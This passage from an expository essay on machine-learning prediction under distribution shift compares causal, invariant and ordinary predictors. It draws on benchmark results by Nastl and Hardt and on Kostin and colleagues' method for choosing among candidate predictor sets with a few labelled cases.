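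In another task, models trained on people without disabilities predict whether disabled people have public health insurance. The features labelled causal include difficulties with sight, hearing and cognition. Presumably almost nobody in the training data has these difficulties, so a model can't learn their effects, whether or not those effects are stable. The problem is that the test inputs lie outside the training data, not that a mechanism has changed, although disability may also directly make people eligible for insurance.

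#### Stable effects of the target

Five tasks had anticausal features. Models using only these features did no better in the training environments than a constant prediction, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new environment. Yet adding anticausal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks.

Bayes' rule can explain this result, which Nastl and Hardt call astounding. Suppose 10% of people have a disease, and a symptom is five times as common among the sick as among the healthy. Someone with the symptom has a 36% chance of being sick, so the best guess is still "healthy" and knowing about the symptom doesn't improve accuracy. In a group with a 20% risk, the same symptom raises the chance to 56%, so the best guess becomes "sick" and accuracy improves. If the symptom is equally informative in the new environment, the improvement carries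 over.

This finding counts against predicting from causes alone, but not against relying on invariance. A set of predictors that includes both causes and effects can be invariant. Machlanski and colleagues argue that a non-causal relation may be stable across all the environments in a study, even if it would fail in another.

#### Mild shifts

Causal predictors have an advantage only when other relations change past the break-even point. Nastl and Hardt checked this in simulations that included causes, effects, confounders and features with no causal link to the target. They shifted one kind of variable at a time, by up to ten standard deviations of its noise. Using all the features gave the best predictions except when a strong shift affected only the effects of the target, in which case using the causal features was better.

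In simulations with 50 predictors, Reddy and colleagues varied the share that were causes rather than effects of the outcome. Ordinary methods generally came closer than specialised ones to the best accuracy in the new environment, although no method was best in every case. Ordinary training can therefore do well even when the predictors in a dataset are not mostly causes.

Under covariate shift, only the distribution of the features changes, so the full set of features is invariant. Nastl and Hardt suggest that their results may be explained by something close to covariate shift, together with flexible models that are nearly optimal on tabular data. They say their findings don't contradict the theory but do cast doubt on whether its assumptions are realistic. This seems right, and advocates of causal methods still need to find real datasets where those methods help.

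### When a benchmark can favour causal predictors

Machlanski and colleagues illustrate what such a dataset would need with a simulation. In a version with only one non-causal feature R,

Y = aX + sR + noise,

where X is the causal feature and s is 1 in training. If R and the noise have variance 1 and R is independent of X, a rule that uses both features has an error of 1 + (1 − s)² in a new environment, while the rule aX has an error of 1 + s².

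| s in the new environment | Both features | X alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | 5 | 2 |

The causal rule wins only if the relation with R loses more than half its strength. (In the usual reading of such an equation, R would be a cause of Y and a change in s would be an intervention on Y, so this is an example of an unstable relation more than of a non-causal one.)

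Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo pointed out in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024) that a benchmark can favour causal predictors only if the spurious correlations in its training data become sufficiently weak, or reverse, in its test data. The coloured digits meet this condition because the link between colour and label reverses in the test images, but many natural datasets may not. Results on a benchmark that fails the condition can still show that ordinary training is good enough for the shifts it contains, but they can't show which method would still predict well if the correlations reversed.

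Nastl and Hardt describe two medical cases that come closer. In the first, researchers used hospital records to find pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home. Patients with asthma had a low risk of death in the records because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. They would not get that treatment at home, so asthma could be linked to a higher risk of death there. Tests on records from other hospitals with the same policy would not reveal the problem.

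In one study, models trained on hospital records from 2001 and 2002 became much less accurate after the hospital changed its information system in 2008. Grouping the raw measurements into clinical concepts chosen by experts made different codes for the same measurement count as one feature and prevented most of the loss. This supports looking for stable features, although the experts found them without an invariance test.

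### Choosing between predictors with a few labelled cases

A hospital often has a few labelled cases of its own, so it can check which predictor works there instead of guarding against every possible shift. Kostin and colleagues ask how much a list of candidate invariant sets helps here. For each set on the list, they fit a linear regression to plentiful data from the old environments. The hard part is choosing among these regressions using only n labelled cases from the new environment.

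They prove that an algorithm can take full advantage of the best candidate if its error in the new environment is lower than every other candidate's by more than about

log(number of candidates) / n,

ignoring constants. The result also requires that the best candidate be nearly optimal, that the old data be plentiful, and that n be at least roughly proportional to the number of predictors.

For 512 candidates and 60 labelled cases, the formula gives about 0.10. Choosing the candidate with the lowest error on those cases has a weaker guarantee, based on the square root of the same quantity, which is about 0.32.

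Their algorithm splits the labelled cases in half. It fits a new regression to the first half and discards any candidate whose predictions differ too much from the regression's. If none survive, it returns the new regression, so a list of bad candidates does little harm. Otherwise it uses the second half to form a weighted average of the surviving candidates, discards those far from the average, and repeats.

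Kostin and colleagues also prove a limit on all algorithms for choosing between two candidates. If the candidates' errors differ by less than about 1/n, no algorithm can reliably achieve an error much closer to the better candidate's than the difference between the two. This limit does little harm, because choosing the wrong candidate adds little error when the two errors are almost the same. They do not settle whether longer lists of candidates require the extra logarithm.

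The main example is a linear version of the skin cancer model. Y is the sum of two causes, A and B, plus noise, and two symptoms, C and D, each equal Y plus noise. Every noise term has variance 1. In the new population, A, B and C shift upwards by t, while the mechanism for D stays the same.

| Predictors | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, B and D | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
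| All four | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 2.11 |

If the old data come from two populations that differ only in A, every set of variables that contains A is invariant across them, and ICP returns A alone. A is a true cause, but it predicts badly on its own because the error grows without limit as B shifts. IRM and risk extrapolation give the same rule as ordinary training on all four variables.

In simulations with only four labelled cases, the algorithm did well when t was small or large. At intermediate values of t, it did worse than the rule based on A, B and D, especially if it started with a long list of candidates. Using eight labelled cases reduced this problem considerably. With a large shift, the algorithm found the right rule even when the list contained every possible set.

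Causal knowledge was most useful for shifts of intermediate size. Ordinary training is adequate for small shifts, and after a large one, a few labelled cases are enough to show which rules are unstable, whether or not the causal graph is known.

Causal knowledge may also still leave a long list of candidate predictor sets. Kostin and colleagues construct a system with d predictors in which one is an effect of Y, the rest are causes of Y, and only the effect's mechanism can change. Even someone who knows all this must keep at least 2^(d−1) + 1 sets of predictors to be sure of including the best one for every possible change. With ten predictors, that is 513 of the 1,024 possible sets.

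One test used a light tunnel, a laboratory device with a lamp, polarising filters and sensors, whose causal structure is known. The task was to predict one sensor's reading from eight other variables, using three old environments with 10,000 measurements each and a new one with a strong shift. Regression on the pooled old data had the highest error, followed by anchor regression and then regression on the variables that ICP returned. The new algorithm, which chose among all the sets that ICP had accepted, had a low error with few labelled cases. With more labelled cases, it also did better than picking the candidate that fitted best.

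Invariance helps in this real case, and the comparison with ICP suggests that the accepted sets are more useful for prediction than their intersection. But the data come from a physical device on which experimenters made targeted interventions, so the assumptions are much more plausible here than for income or voting.

In a second test with the same device, Kostin and colleagues predicted the lamp's brightness from camera images. ERM, IRM and GroupDRO produced very similar models, all with high errors in the new environment. They attribute this to a lack of variety in the three training environments and the flexibility of the image features. Their algorithm chose among 21 such models, trained on different combinations of environments, and was the only method that combined the advantages of the old models and the new labelled images.

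They also used data on the activity of ten genes in human cells, with a different gene suppressed in each environment except the first. ICP had found a few plausible causes in the yeast study, but here it rejected every set of predictors, even with fewer environments. They attribute this to the many unobserved genes and possibly nonlinear relations. The algorithm therefore had to start from all 512 subsets of the nine predictors, so any gain over the other methods in this test came from checking ordinary regressions against labelled cells rather than from knowing which relations were invariant.
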